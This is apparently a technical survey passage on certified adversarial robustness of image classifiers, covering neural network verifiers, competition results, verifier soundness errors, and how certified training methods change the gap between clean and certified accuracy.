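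The correctly classified images on which an attack succeeds all count as boundary error. Only the undecided images could include proof slack, meaning images that are robust but that the verifier failed to certify. If the verifier decides every image, certified accuracy equals true robust accuracy, and the whole gap between clean and certified accuracy is boundary error.

### Exact answers for small networks

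Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, verified nine MNIST networks and two CIFAR-10 networks this way. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Their verifier gives each unstable neuron an unknown a that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y has to satisfy

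y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

The first and third conditions force y to be 0 when a = 0, and the second and fourth force y to equal z when a = 1. The answer is exact because a must be a whole number. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions would describe the triangle relaxation. Neurons that never change state don't need an a, so the verifier starts with fast interval bounds and uses slower linear programming only for neurons whose state is still unclear.

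Tjeng and colleagues allowed 20 minutes per image. For five of the nine MNIST networks, the verifier decided all 10,000 test images. The table converts some of their error rates into accuracies, with ℓ∞ radii:

| Network and training | Radius | Clean | Certified | Broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, Wong and Kolter's method | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.62% | 2.49% | 0% |
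| MNIST, same architecture and method | 0.4 | 73.87% | 51.02% | 22.85% | 0% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.26% | 5.72% | 0% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 99.04% | 92.79% | 3.25% | 3.00% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, semidefinite certificate | 0.1 | 95.82% | 69.19% | 10.18% | 16.45% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, Wong and Kolter's method | 2/255 | 60.86% | 49.80% | 10.70% | 0.36% |
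| CIFAR-10, ResNet, Wong and Kolter's method | 8/255 | 27.07% | 22.40% | 4.36% | 0.31% |

In the first three rows, the gap is entirely boundary error. In the fifth row, most of the gap consists of undecided images. Another verifier, based on semidefinite programming, certified 372 of that network's 1,645 undecided images, so combining the two verifiers reduces the undecided share from 16.45% to 12.73%.

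These results also help to answer a more general question. When an attack fails to break an image and a fast method fails to certify it, is the image usually robust? Tjeng and colleagues tested four versions of the small convolutional network, each trained with Wong and Kolter's method for a different radius, and the complete verifier decided every image. It therefore settled all the images that PGD and Wong and Kolter's own fast bound had left open:

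| Radius | Left open by PGD and the fast bound | Turned out broken | Turned out robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.71% | 0.27% | 1.44% |
| 0.2 | 7.96% | 1.14% | 6.82% |
| 0.3 | 12.33% | 3.09% | 9.24% |
| 0.4 | 23.27% | 9.76% | 13.51% |

Most of the unresolved images were robust, so most of the uncertainty came from the proof method failing to certify robust images. But at the largest radius, 42% of the unresolved images had an adversarial example that PGD had missed. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one was only just within the radius. Stronger attacks such as AutoAttack would probably miss fewer.

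### Why some images stay undecided

The total number of neurons is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The small convolutional MNIST network has 4,804 ReLUs. In the version trained with Wong and Kolter's method for radius 0.1, an average of 121 ReLUs were unstable for each image, and verification took 3.5 seconds. With adversarial training, the averages were 546 unstable ReLUs and 136 seconds. Verification left only 0.31% of images undecided for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, which has 107,496 ReLUs, compared with 16.45% for the MNIST network with the semidefinite certificate, which has 500.

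The gap also depends on the software used for verification. For the network in the first row of the table of accuracies, Tjeng and colleagues replaced Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, with two free alternatives. The undecided share rose from zero to 0.52% with one and 3.80% with the other, which was slower. With the slower program, the gap more than doubled, from 2.49 to 5.41 points, although the network and the radius were the same.

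Small changes to the weights can have an even larger effect. In the network with 500 ReLUs, many weights were close to zero. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero, then rescaled the rest. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 95.82% to 95.78%, but certified accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74%. The share of images with a known adversarial example, including those misclassified from the start, rose slightly from 14.36% to 15.03%. The gap almost halved, from 26.6 to 14.0 points, without clear evidence that the network had become more robust. The verifier clearly became better able to reach a decision, as the undecided share fell from 16.45% to 3.23%.

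Li and colleagues list the largest datasets that each type of method had reached by the time of their survey: MNIST or CIFAR-10 for complete methods, Tiny ImageNet for linear relaxations, and full ImageNet for randomized smoothing. They also cite a theorem showing that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a certified radius that is even a fixed fraction of the true one.

A larger radius makes more neurons unstable in a given network, which makes proofs harder. But it also makes adversarial examples easier to find, so the share of undecided images does not necessarily keep rising. At a radius of zero, the verifier only has to run the network, and at a very large radius, almost every image has an easily found adversarial example. The hard cases occur between these extremes, when the nearest adversarial example is just inside or just outside the perturbation set.

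### How much current verifiers leave open

More recent figures come from the VNN-COMP competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe six image classifiers with certified training, which should make them relatively easy to verify. Each was tested with α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The networks have either a standard or a wider version of the same convolutional architecture. The broken share below is the part of the gap that remains after subtracting the timeouts:

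| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Version | Clean | Certified | Broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 10.92% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 10.76% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 20.36% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 21.82% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 11.04% | 2.36% |
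| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 9.53% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, the wider CIFAR-10 network has higher clean accuracy but much lower certified accuracy. Its larger gap comes entirely from timeouts, as the verifier found adversarial examples for almost the same share of images on both networks. True robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one. Either could be the more robust, so these results don't show that the wider network's extra accuracy came at the expense of robustness.

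The undecided share is much smaller at 8/255, where most of the gap is boundary error. The networks for each radius were trained separately, so this does not show that a larger radius makes a given network easier to verify. Training for a larger radius probably restricts the network more and leaves fewer unstable neurons. It also lowers clean accuracy by about 26 points.

Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out, which is 5%. Those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing time.

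The competition used 60 cases from these networks, deliberately including many slow ones, with an average time limit of six minutes per case. α,β-CROWN decided 38, proving robustness in 27 and finding counterexamples in 11. SuperSimple, a minimal tool that runs PGD and then a linear relaxation without branching, found as many counterexamples but proved robustness in none of the cases.

Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%, and Vibecheck came second with 3,108. These rates don't measure how many ordinary test images a verifier can decide, because the cases also include aircraft controllers and database software, and some contributors removed the easy images. For CIFAR-100, for example, the benchmark's organisers removed every image that plain CROWN could certify, and α,β-CROWN decided 160 of the remaining 200.

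### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and other random choices during training, such as the order of the images. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small four-layer ResNets on MNIST with different seeds and no robust training. They stopped each run when test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, for up to five minutes per image at each radius.

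They repeated the experiment with photographs of the surface of Mars from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The task was to decide whether a picture contains frost, and training stopped at 84% accuracy. The images were reduced to the size and greyscale format of MNIST. The averages and standard deviations across the ten networks were:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Average certified | Standard deviation |
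|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

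The standard deviation of clean accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 points on Mars frost, but the best and worst MNIST networks differed by 83 points in certified robustness. Networks with nearly identical clean accuracy can therefore differ greatly in what a verifier can prove about them. Clean accuracy was so similar partly because every run stopped at the same threshold. Some networks may have trained for longer than others, which could explain part of the difference in certified robustness.

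With 100 images, sampling error is about five points when half of them are certified, far too small to explain a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Ten networks give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the true figure is probably at least 20 points. On Mars frost, the standard deviations at the five smaller radii are between 4.9 and 6.3 points, not much more than sampling error alone could produce. Only the standard deviation at the largest radius, 11.8 points, is clearly more than that.

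The same problem affects a second finding. Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves to test whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 96.6% on MNIST but as low as 31.1% on Mars frost, so they concluded that choosing a lucky seed may not help on new data. But with 50 images in each half, sampling error is about seven points, enough to hide most of the differences between the Mars networks. With ten networks, a correlation of 31% is also compatible with a true value from about −40% to 79%.

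Le and Cao count only the images that the verifier proved robust. They do not report how many of the others had counterexamples and how many timed out, so their results do not show whether the seeds changed the networks' robustness or only how easy the networks were to verify. The MNIST radius of 0.007 is less than a tenth of the usual 0.1, and the networks were not trained to be easier to verify, so many of the failures may well be timeouts. An attack on the same 100 images would have taken little computation and put an upper limit on each network's true robust accuracy.

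Their definition of robustness also requires only that the model's answer stay the same, even if it is wrong. This hardly matters for MNIST, where the networks are over 99% accurate. On Mars frost, about 16% of the answers are wrong, so certified accuracy could be well below the figures in the table.

Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the largest improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the 11 gives a confidence interval. The comparison is a good reason to train with several seeds, but it does not show that those improvements are due to luck, because the papers study methods designed to improve certified robustness, while Le and Cao used ordinary training. Le and Cao also chose radii at which certified robustness falls steeply. On MNIST, average certified robustness drops by about 30 points for every 0.001 added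 to the radius, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in the radius a network can withstand.

### When a certificate is wrong

All these figures depend on the verifiers' proofs being valid, but verifiers are programs and can produce wrong results. One source of error is floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, but the network rounds numbers when it runs. Different hardware may also add the same numbers in a different order, so an input change that alters the network's answer on one machine may not alter it on another.

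This happened in the 2025 competition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The organisers therefore scored the results twice, once with an exact check of the counterexamples and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, so some proofs from other tools became errors. NNV lost 2.5% of its accepted proofs, CORA 1.9%, NeuralSAT 0.9% and PyRAT 0.2%, while α,β-CROWN lost none of its 1,493.

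Some of the lost proofs may have been correct. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the property being checked, so a proof of the original property and a counterexample to the relaxed one can both be correct. In 2026, only a counterexample that passed the exact check could overturn a proof. That year α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result and NeuralSAT had 94, about 3% of its answers. This count includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. On a separate benchmark that Manino and colleagues built for floating-point errors, which Le and Cao cite, 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were incorrect.

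Running the network on a claimed counterexample shows whether it is real, but a false proof may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. In the 2026 results for small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. The scores therefore do not show whether ACT's additional proofs are correct.

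Two other benchmarks test for such errors directly. One turns 3-SAT formulas with known answers into 100 small networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, got all 100 right. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples designed to be hard for attacks to find. Across 60 cases, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and gave one wrong answer, while SuperSimple's PGD attack found none.

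If all of a verifier's errors were false proofs, an error rate of 1% to 3% could inflate certified accuracy by up to about 1 to 3 percentage points. This is small compared with most gaps in this section, but about as large as some improvements that papers report. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Networks too large to verify

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the competition tests them at a radius of only 1/255. α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 cases undecided. The benchmark is deliberately difficult because it excludes images that a simpler method can prove robust, but leading image and language models have many thousands of times as many parameters as these transformers.

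Proofs are sometimes possible even for large networks. VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its cases. However, some of those cases allow only one pixel to change, which leaves far fewer neurons unstable than a change to the whole image would.

For large models and the usual perturbation sets, a complete verifier is likely to time out on nearly every image for which an attack finds no adversarial example. Certified accuracy would then be close to zero, and the gap would nearly equal the model's clean accuracy, regardless of how robust the model is.

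## Evidence from training one architecture in several ways

Researchers can isolate the effect of training on the gap by training one architecture with different losses. Most of this work uses CNN7, an image classifier with seven convolutional and linear layers. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the gap between its clean and certified accuracy ranges from about 10 points to nearly 89, depending on the loss. Radii in this section are ℓ∞ unless marked otherwise.

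### Three losses for the same network

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss on the training images. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the margins. If mᵢ is the margin of the correct class over rival i, then

L(m) = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ))

where the sum runs over all the rivals. The loss is close to zero when every margin is large, and it grows as any margin falls. Ordinary training computes it on unaltered images. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that retrained the main methods under the same conditions, report that ordinary training gives CNN7 a clean accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10.

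For robustness, the quantity to lower is the worst-case loss, which is the highest value of L anywhere in the perturbation set. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so training methods replace it with something cheaper. Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on each training image and computes the loss at the altered image x_adv that the attack finds. This is one point in the set, so its loss cannot exceed the worst case. Certified training with interval bounds computes a lower bound on every margin over the whole set and puts those bounds into L. Smaller margins give a larger loss, so the result cannot be less than the worst case:

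loss at x_adv ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss from interval bounds

Suppose an image has only one rival class, with these margins:

| Where the margin comes from | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| Altered image found by PGD | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| True minimum over the set | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Interval lower bound | −1.0 | 1.313 |

The image's true minimum margin is 0.3, so it is robust, but interval bounds cannot certify it because their lower bound is −1. Adversarial training raises the margin at the points the attack finds, but its loss does not fall just because the bound moves closer to the true minimum. Interval training can reduce both boundary error and proof slack, because it can lower its loss by raising the true margins or by changing the weights to tighten the bounds.

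Interval training also takes less computation than training with a ten-step attack. It needs about twice as much as ordinary training, whereas the attack raises the total to about eleven times as much. But interval bounds are so wide at first that training at the full radius is unstable, so the radius usually starts at zero and increases slowly. For a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues spread the increase over 80 of their 160 passes through the training images.

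### Losses between the two bounds

The best recent methods combine an attack with interval bounds. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − α) · L(m_adv) + α · L(m_int)

m_adv holds the margins at x_adv, m_int holds the interval bounds, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. In the example, α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.558, close to the true worst case of 0.554. In practice, developers don't know the true worst-case loss during training, so they choose α by trial and error. A similar method, CC-IBP, averages the margins before computing the loss.

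SABR computes interval bounds over a small box inside the perturbation set. It first finds an adversarial example, then moves that point inwards just far enough for a box of radius λε to fit inside the set. Its loss is

L(m_box)

where m_box holds the interval bounds for the small box. With λ = 1 this is plain interval training, and with λ = 0 it is adversarial training. Values in between leave out most of the perturbation set, so the loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. The final certificates are still valid, because a separate verifier checks the finished network over the whole set.

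Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Melis and colleagues use a CNN7 with adversarial training as the teacher and train a second CNN7 with the loss

(1 − α) · KL(P_T(x) ‖ P_S(x_adv)) + α · L(m_int)

P_T(x) is the teacher's list of class probabilities for the unaltered image, and P_S(x_adv) is the student's list for the attacked image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the two lists match. The student therefore learns to respond to an attacked image as the teacher responds to the original. If the teacher gives 90% to cat and 5% to dog, the divergence is smallest when the student's margin between them is log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. The ordinary adversarial loss has no such target because it keeps falling as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes training smoother.

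*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss to match the student's last-hidden-layer outputs, instead of its class probabilities, to the teacher's. For each neuron in that layer, the method takes a range of possible student outputs, based on the attack and the interval bounds, and penalises the end of the range farther from the teacher's output.

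### A teacher and its student

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues' two networks differ as follows. The last three rows follow from the first three:

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.67% | 79.21% |
| Attacked accuracy | 72.41% | 68.39% |
| Certified accuracy | about 0% | 65.08% |
| Gap | about 88.7 points | 14.1 points |
| Boundary error | 16.3 to 88.7 points | 10.8 to 14.1 points |
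| Proof slack | 0 to 72.4 points | 0 to 3.3 points |

At least 16.3 points of the teacher's gap are boundary error, because AutoAttack flipped those answers. The other 72.4 points could be boundary error or slack. Only 3.3 points of the student's gap are unresolved, so most of that gap must be boundary error.

The student's much smaller gap does not show that it is more robust than the teacher. The teacher may well be more robust, although nobody can prove it. The student's true robust accuracy is at most 68.39%, while the teacher's could be as high as 72.41%. The student could be more robust only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for the teacher on at least 4% of the test images, and it missed them for the student on at most 3.3%.

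The teacher's certified accuracy of about 0% comes from only ten test images. Not all ten necessarily reached the 1,000-second time limit, because the teacher may have misclassified some or failed under attack. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true certified accuracy of up to about 26%. The sample is small because a full test could take 84 days, if each of the 7,241 images that survived AutoAttack used the full 1,000 seconds. The student's full test set took three days to verify.

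De Palma checked 500 images for a similar teacher, which had 88.23% clean accuracy and 73.26% accuracy under attack. The verifier certified 1.2% of them, so a figure near zero appears to be right for CIFAR-10. For Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, Melis and colleagues again report about 0% from ten images, but De Palma's teacher had 17.4% certified accuracy on 500. This difference may come from the teachers' different training or from chance, since a network with 17.4% certified accuracy would have no certified images in about 15% of random samples of ten.

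Even 500 images can be unrepresentative. De Palma's Tiny ImageNet student has 32.6% certified accuracy on the first 500 test images but only 32.30% attacked accuracy on the full test set. Certified accuracy cannot exceed attacked accuracy on the same images, so the first 500 must be easier than average, and the difference between the two figures is meaningless.

Melis and colleagues also trained students without interval bounds. When one student was trained to imitate the teacher only on unaltered images, its clean accuracy rose to 89.89%, but its attacked accuracy fell from the teacher's 72.41% to 30.72%, so its boundary error is at least 59 points. Another student, trained to imitate the teacher's answers while under attack, had 88.64% clean and 73.62% attacked accuracy. The two students share an architecture and a teacher and have almost equal clean accuracy, but the first is far more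 vulnerable to attack.

### A smaller gap in a worse model

The next table compares certified training methods for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The first four rows are from Mao and colleagues, the fifth is from Melis and colleagues, and the last is De Palma's average over six runs. "Broken" is clean minus attacked accuracy, and "undecided" is attacked minus certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and the tighter CROWN bounds for the output.

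| Training | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Gap | Broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (IBP) | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 11.50 | 11.39 | 0.11 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% | 10.49 | 10.32 | 0.17 |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 14.25 | 12.30 | 1.95 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 14.41 | 11.13 | 3.28 |
| Distillation of class probabilities | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 14.13 | 10.82 | 3.31 |
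| Distillation of hidden-layer outputs | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 17.16 | 10.97 | 6.19 |

The network trained with plain interval training has a gap of 11.5 points, compared with 14.1 for Melis and colleagues' student network. But the student is better on every measure of accuracy. Its certified accuracy of 65.08% is higher than the interval-trained network's attacked accuracy of 56.10%, so it is more robust by at least 8.98 points, regardless of how many of the undecided images are robust. The interval-trained network has the smaller gap because it misclassifies nearly a third of the unaltered images.

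The broken share is similar in every row, between 10.3 and 12.3 points, even though clean accuracy ranges from 67% to 82%. The gaps differ mostly because the undecided share ranges from 0.1 to 6.2 points. The three groups used different verifiers and time limits, so part of that difference may come from the software. The interval-trained network's gap is almost entirely boundary error. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports a gap with no undecided share, for a smaller CIFAR-10 network with CROWN-IBP training. On 200 test images at 2/255, the network's clean accuracy was 54.00% and its attacked and certified accuracy were both 39.50%, so the attack broke every image in the 14.5-point gap.

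De Palma's repeated runs give a more controlled example of a gap that grows as a model improves. Without a teacher, CC-IBP averaged 79.83% clean, 69.03% attacked and 63.51% certified accuracy. Adding the teacher raised these by 1.8, 1.6 and 0.9 points, and for each measure the 95% confidence intervals with and without the teacher don't overlap. The gap between clean and certified accuracy grew from 16.3 to 17.2 points because clean accuracy rose more.

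The network with the highest clean accuracy in the table does not have the highest certified accuracy. De Palma's method scores 2.4 points higher than Melis and colleagues' method on clean accuracy but 0.65 points lower on certified accuracy. Such a small difference between two groups' results is weak evidence, so Melis and colleagues ran both methods with the same teacher, training code and verifier. De Palma's method again had higher clean accuracy (81.04% compared with 79.21%), but its certified accuracy was 5.4 points lower (59.80% compared with 65.20%).

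In that comparison, however, De Palma's method also had the higher attacked accuracy, at 69.97% compared with 68.38%. The ranges for true robust accuracy overlap, so either network could be more robust. Certified accuracy was nearly five points higher in De Palma's own runs than in Melis and colleagues' version. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the difference between the two methods.

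Different training methods tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues took six networks, each trained with a different certified training method, and counted how many had a certificate for each MNIST test image at a radius of 0.3. None of the networks had a certificate for 452 of the 10,000 images, and all six had one for 9,180. If the networks had failed independently, the expected counts would have been almost zero and 6,816. Some images may be intrinsically difficult, as Mao and colleagues suggest. But all six methods rely on interval bounds, so a shared weakness in the training could also contribute.

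### Why loose bounds train better than tight ones

Training with a tighter upper bound often gives worse results, even though the bound is closer to the true worst-case loss. In Mao and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain interval training reached 35.28% certified accuracy, while CROWN-IBP, which uses a tighter bound, reached 32.59%.

Tighter bounds may give poor results in training because they can change abruptly when the weights change slightly. CROWN usually gives the lower line of an unstable neuron slope 1 if the positive part of the neuron's range is longer than the negative part, and slope 0 otherwise. For a range from −1 to 0.99, the slope is 0, and the line's value at −1 is 0. If a small weight change raises the upper end of the range to 1.01, the slope becomes 1 and the value at −1 drops to −1. This can make the loss jump, which the gradient does not predict. Interval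 bounds have no such switch and change continuously with the weights. Mao and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute the poor results to discontinuity, lack of smoothness and high sensitivity.

Interval training also changes the network until interval bounds on its outputs are tight. As in the earlier example of two identical neurons, interval bounds are loose when a network subtracts two copies of the same input, but exact when it adds them. An interval loss penalises the subtraction for variation that cannot occur, so training favours weights whose effects add up over weights whose effects cancel. This makes the network easy to certify, which is why plain interval training left only 0.11% of images undecided. But restricting the weights also limits what the network can compute, which probably explains much of its low clean accuracy.

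Mao and colleagues measured this effect by dividing the true width of the output range, estimated with a local linear approximation, by the width from interval bounds. A ratio of 1 means the interval bounds are exact. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with higher certified accuracy had lower ratios, and the best had ratios close to zero. At the larger radii, the ratios were much higher and had no clear relation to certified accuracy.

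At small radii, interval bounds alone are loose for the best networks, which need only enough interval training for branch and bound to finish. Melis and colleagues trained their student network at radius 2/255 with a weight of only 0.01 on the interval loss. Interval training also reduces the number of unstable neurons, which branch and bound has to split. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many unstable neurons in an interval-trained network as in one trained with a strong form of adversarial training.

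Too little weight on the interval loss makes verification fail. When Melis and colleagues gradually lowered the weight on Tiny ImageNet, clean and attacked accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. Past that peak, the gap between clean and certified accuracy widened while attacked accuracy was still improving, so the increase came from undecided images.

Tighter bounds sometimes give better results than loose ones. After more thorough tuning, Kaulen and colleagues obtained 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy with CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for plain interval training. The best settings at 2/255 kept a substantial share of CROWN-IBP's tighter bounds until the end of training, while the best settings at 8/255 had switched almost entirely to interval bounds.

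### When certified training lowers attacked accuracy

Plain interval training gives CNN7 56.10% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 16 points less than adversarial training gives. Certified training can therefore make a network easier to attack even when it makes the network easier to certify.

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) systematically compared certified and adversarial training in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, before most of the mixed losses were in wide use. On CIFAR-10, the best certified training method had up to 25 points less clean accuracy than adversarial training and up to 15 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. On Tiny ImageNet, the gaps were up to 35 and 20 points. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, however, certified training had the higher accuracy under attack. They also found that the tightest relaxation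 they tried, Wong and Kolter's, worked best for ℓ2 changes and for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, another exception to the rule that training works better with loose bounds.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues used an artificial task in ten dimensions to test whether the data made the lost accuracy unavoidable. The two classes lie on spheres, one inside the other, with a distance of 20 between them. Changes had an ℓ2 length of at most 5, so a boundary halfway between the spheres would classify every point correctly, even after a change. They allowed changes only along a few fixed directions, which they could search completely, so they measured robust accuracy exactly. With Wong and Kolter's certified training, clean accuracy was up to 25 points lower than with adversarial training, and robust accuracy was up to 45 points lower. Because a boundary with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists, the training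 method must be responsible for the loss.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute the loss to unstable neurons, which become more common as the radius grows. At these neurons, certified training penalises the network for outputs that no actual change to the input can produce. In their experiments, the disadvantage of certified training was greater at larger radii and when the two spheres were closer together.

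The mixed losses have recovered most of the lost attacked accuracy at small radii. At 2/255, the attacked accuracy of Melis and colleagues' student is 4.0 points below its teacher's. At 8/255, the student's attacked accuracy is 5.3 points lower (36.69% vs. 41.99%), but its clean accuracy is almost 20 points lower (53.69% vs. 73.55%). The student's certified accuracy at 8/255 is 35.84%, close to its attacked accuracy, so nearly all of the 17.9-point gap between its clean and certified accuracy is boundary error.

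### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Each certified training method has settings, such as α in MTL-IBP, that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. A paper that reports one setting gives one point on a curve, and the ranking of two methods can depend on which points their developers choose. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared whole curves, known as Pareto fronts. A configuration is on the front if no other configuration has higher accuracy on one measure without lower accuracy on the other.

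They tuned four methods for CNN7 with an automatic search that ran 300 training trials per method on each benchmark. To save time, the search scored each trial with fast incomplete verifiers. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the best configurations for up to 1,000 seconds per image. These are some of the CIFAR-10 configurations from the resulting fronts:

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
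|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

At 2/255, the newer methods SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly better than plain interval training. At 8/255, certified accuracy differs by less than one point across the four methods, and all four contribute to the combined front. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. The stall seems to be specific to interval training of ReLU networks, which reaches about 35% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Melis and colleagues list SortNet, a network with a built-in Lipschitz limit in the ℓ∞ norm, at 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy.

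The gap is a poor guide to choosing a point on one of these curves. Another SABR configuration at 2/255 has 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, a gap of 17.9 points. Moving from there to the SABR configuration in the table reduces the gap by 2.1 points, but 1.8 of those points come from lower clean accuracy and only 0.3 from higher certified accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that published scores are too high, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use for the final results. The team did the same in their main experiments to keep the results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images for tuning and the test images only for the final evaluation. At 2/255, every resulting front was worse than the one from tuning on the test images, and at 8/255 almost every one was. Setting aside those training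 images may also have left less data for training, which would account for part of the drop.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. On Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 28.19% for their student and 27.73% for MTL-IBP with Mao and colleagues' settings. That 0.46-point lead is within the half point that Kaulen and colleagues treat as insignificant, because results vary by about that much between random seeds. With Kaulen and colleagues' settings, MTL-IBP reaches 30.67%, and its clean accuracy is only 0.3 points below the student's.

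## Evidence from comparing many published models

Researchers have compared many published models to test whether the more accurate of two models is usually also the more robust. Most of these networks are too large to certify, so the comparisons use accuracy under attack, which is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Higher clean accuracy usually goes with higher accuracy under attack among robustly trained models but not among ordinary ones, and there are large exceptions in both groups.

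### Eighteen ordinary models

In an early large comparison, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), Su, Zhang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet models trained without robust training. The models ranged from AlexNet (2012), with 56.9% clean accuracy, to NASNet (2017), with 82.7%.

Attacked accuracy at today's usual radius would not separate such models, because attacks break nearly every image for an ordinary network. Su and colleagues instead searched for the smallest change that would make a model give one particular wrong answer, which they picked at random for each image. They started from 1,000 images and left out those that the model already misclassified. For the six models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, the average ℓ∞ distance followed the line

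distance = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(1 − clean accuracy)

This gives about 0.038 (9.6/255) for AlexNet and 0.011 (2.8/255) for NASNet. Halving a model's error lowers the distance by about 0.02.

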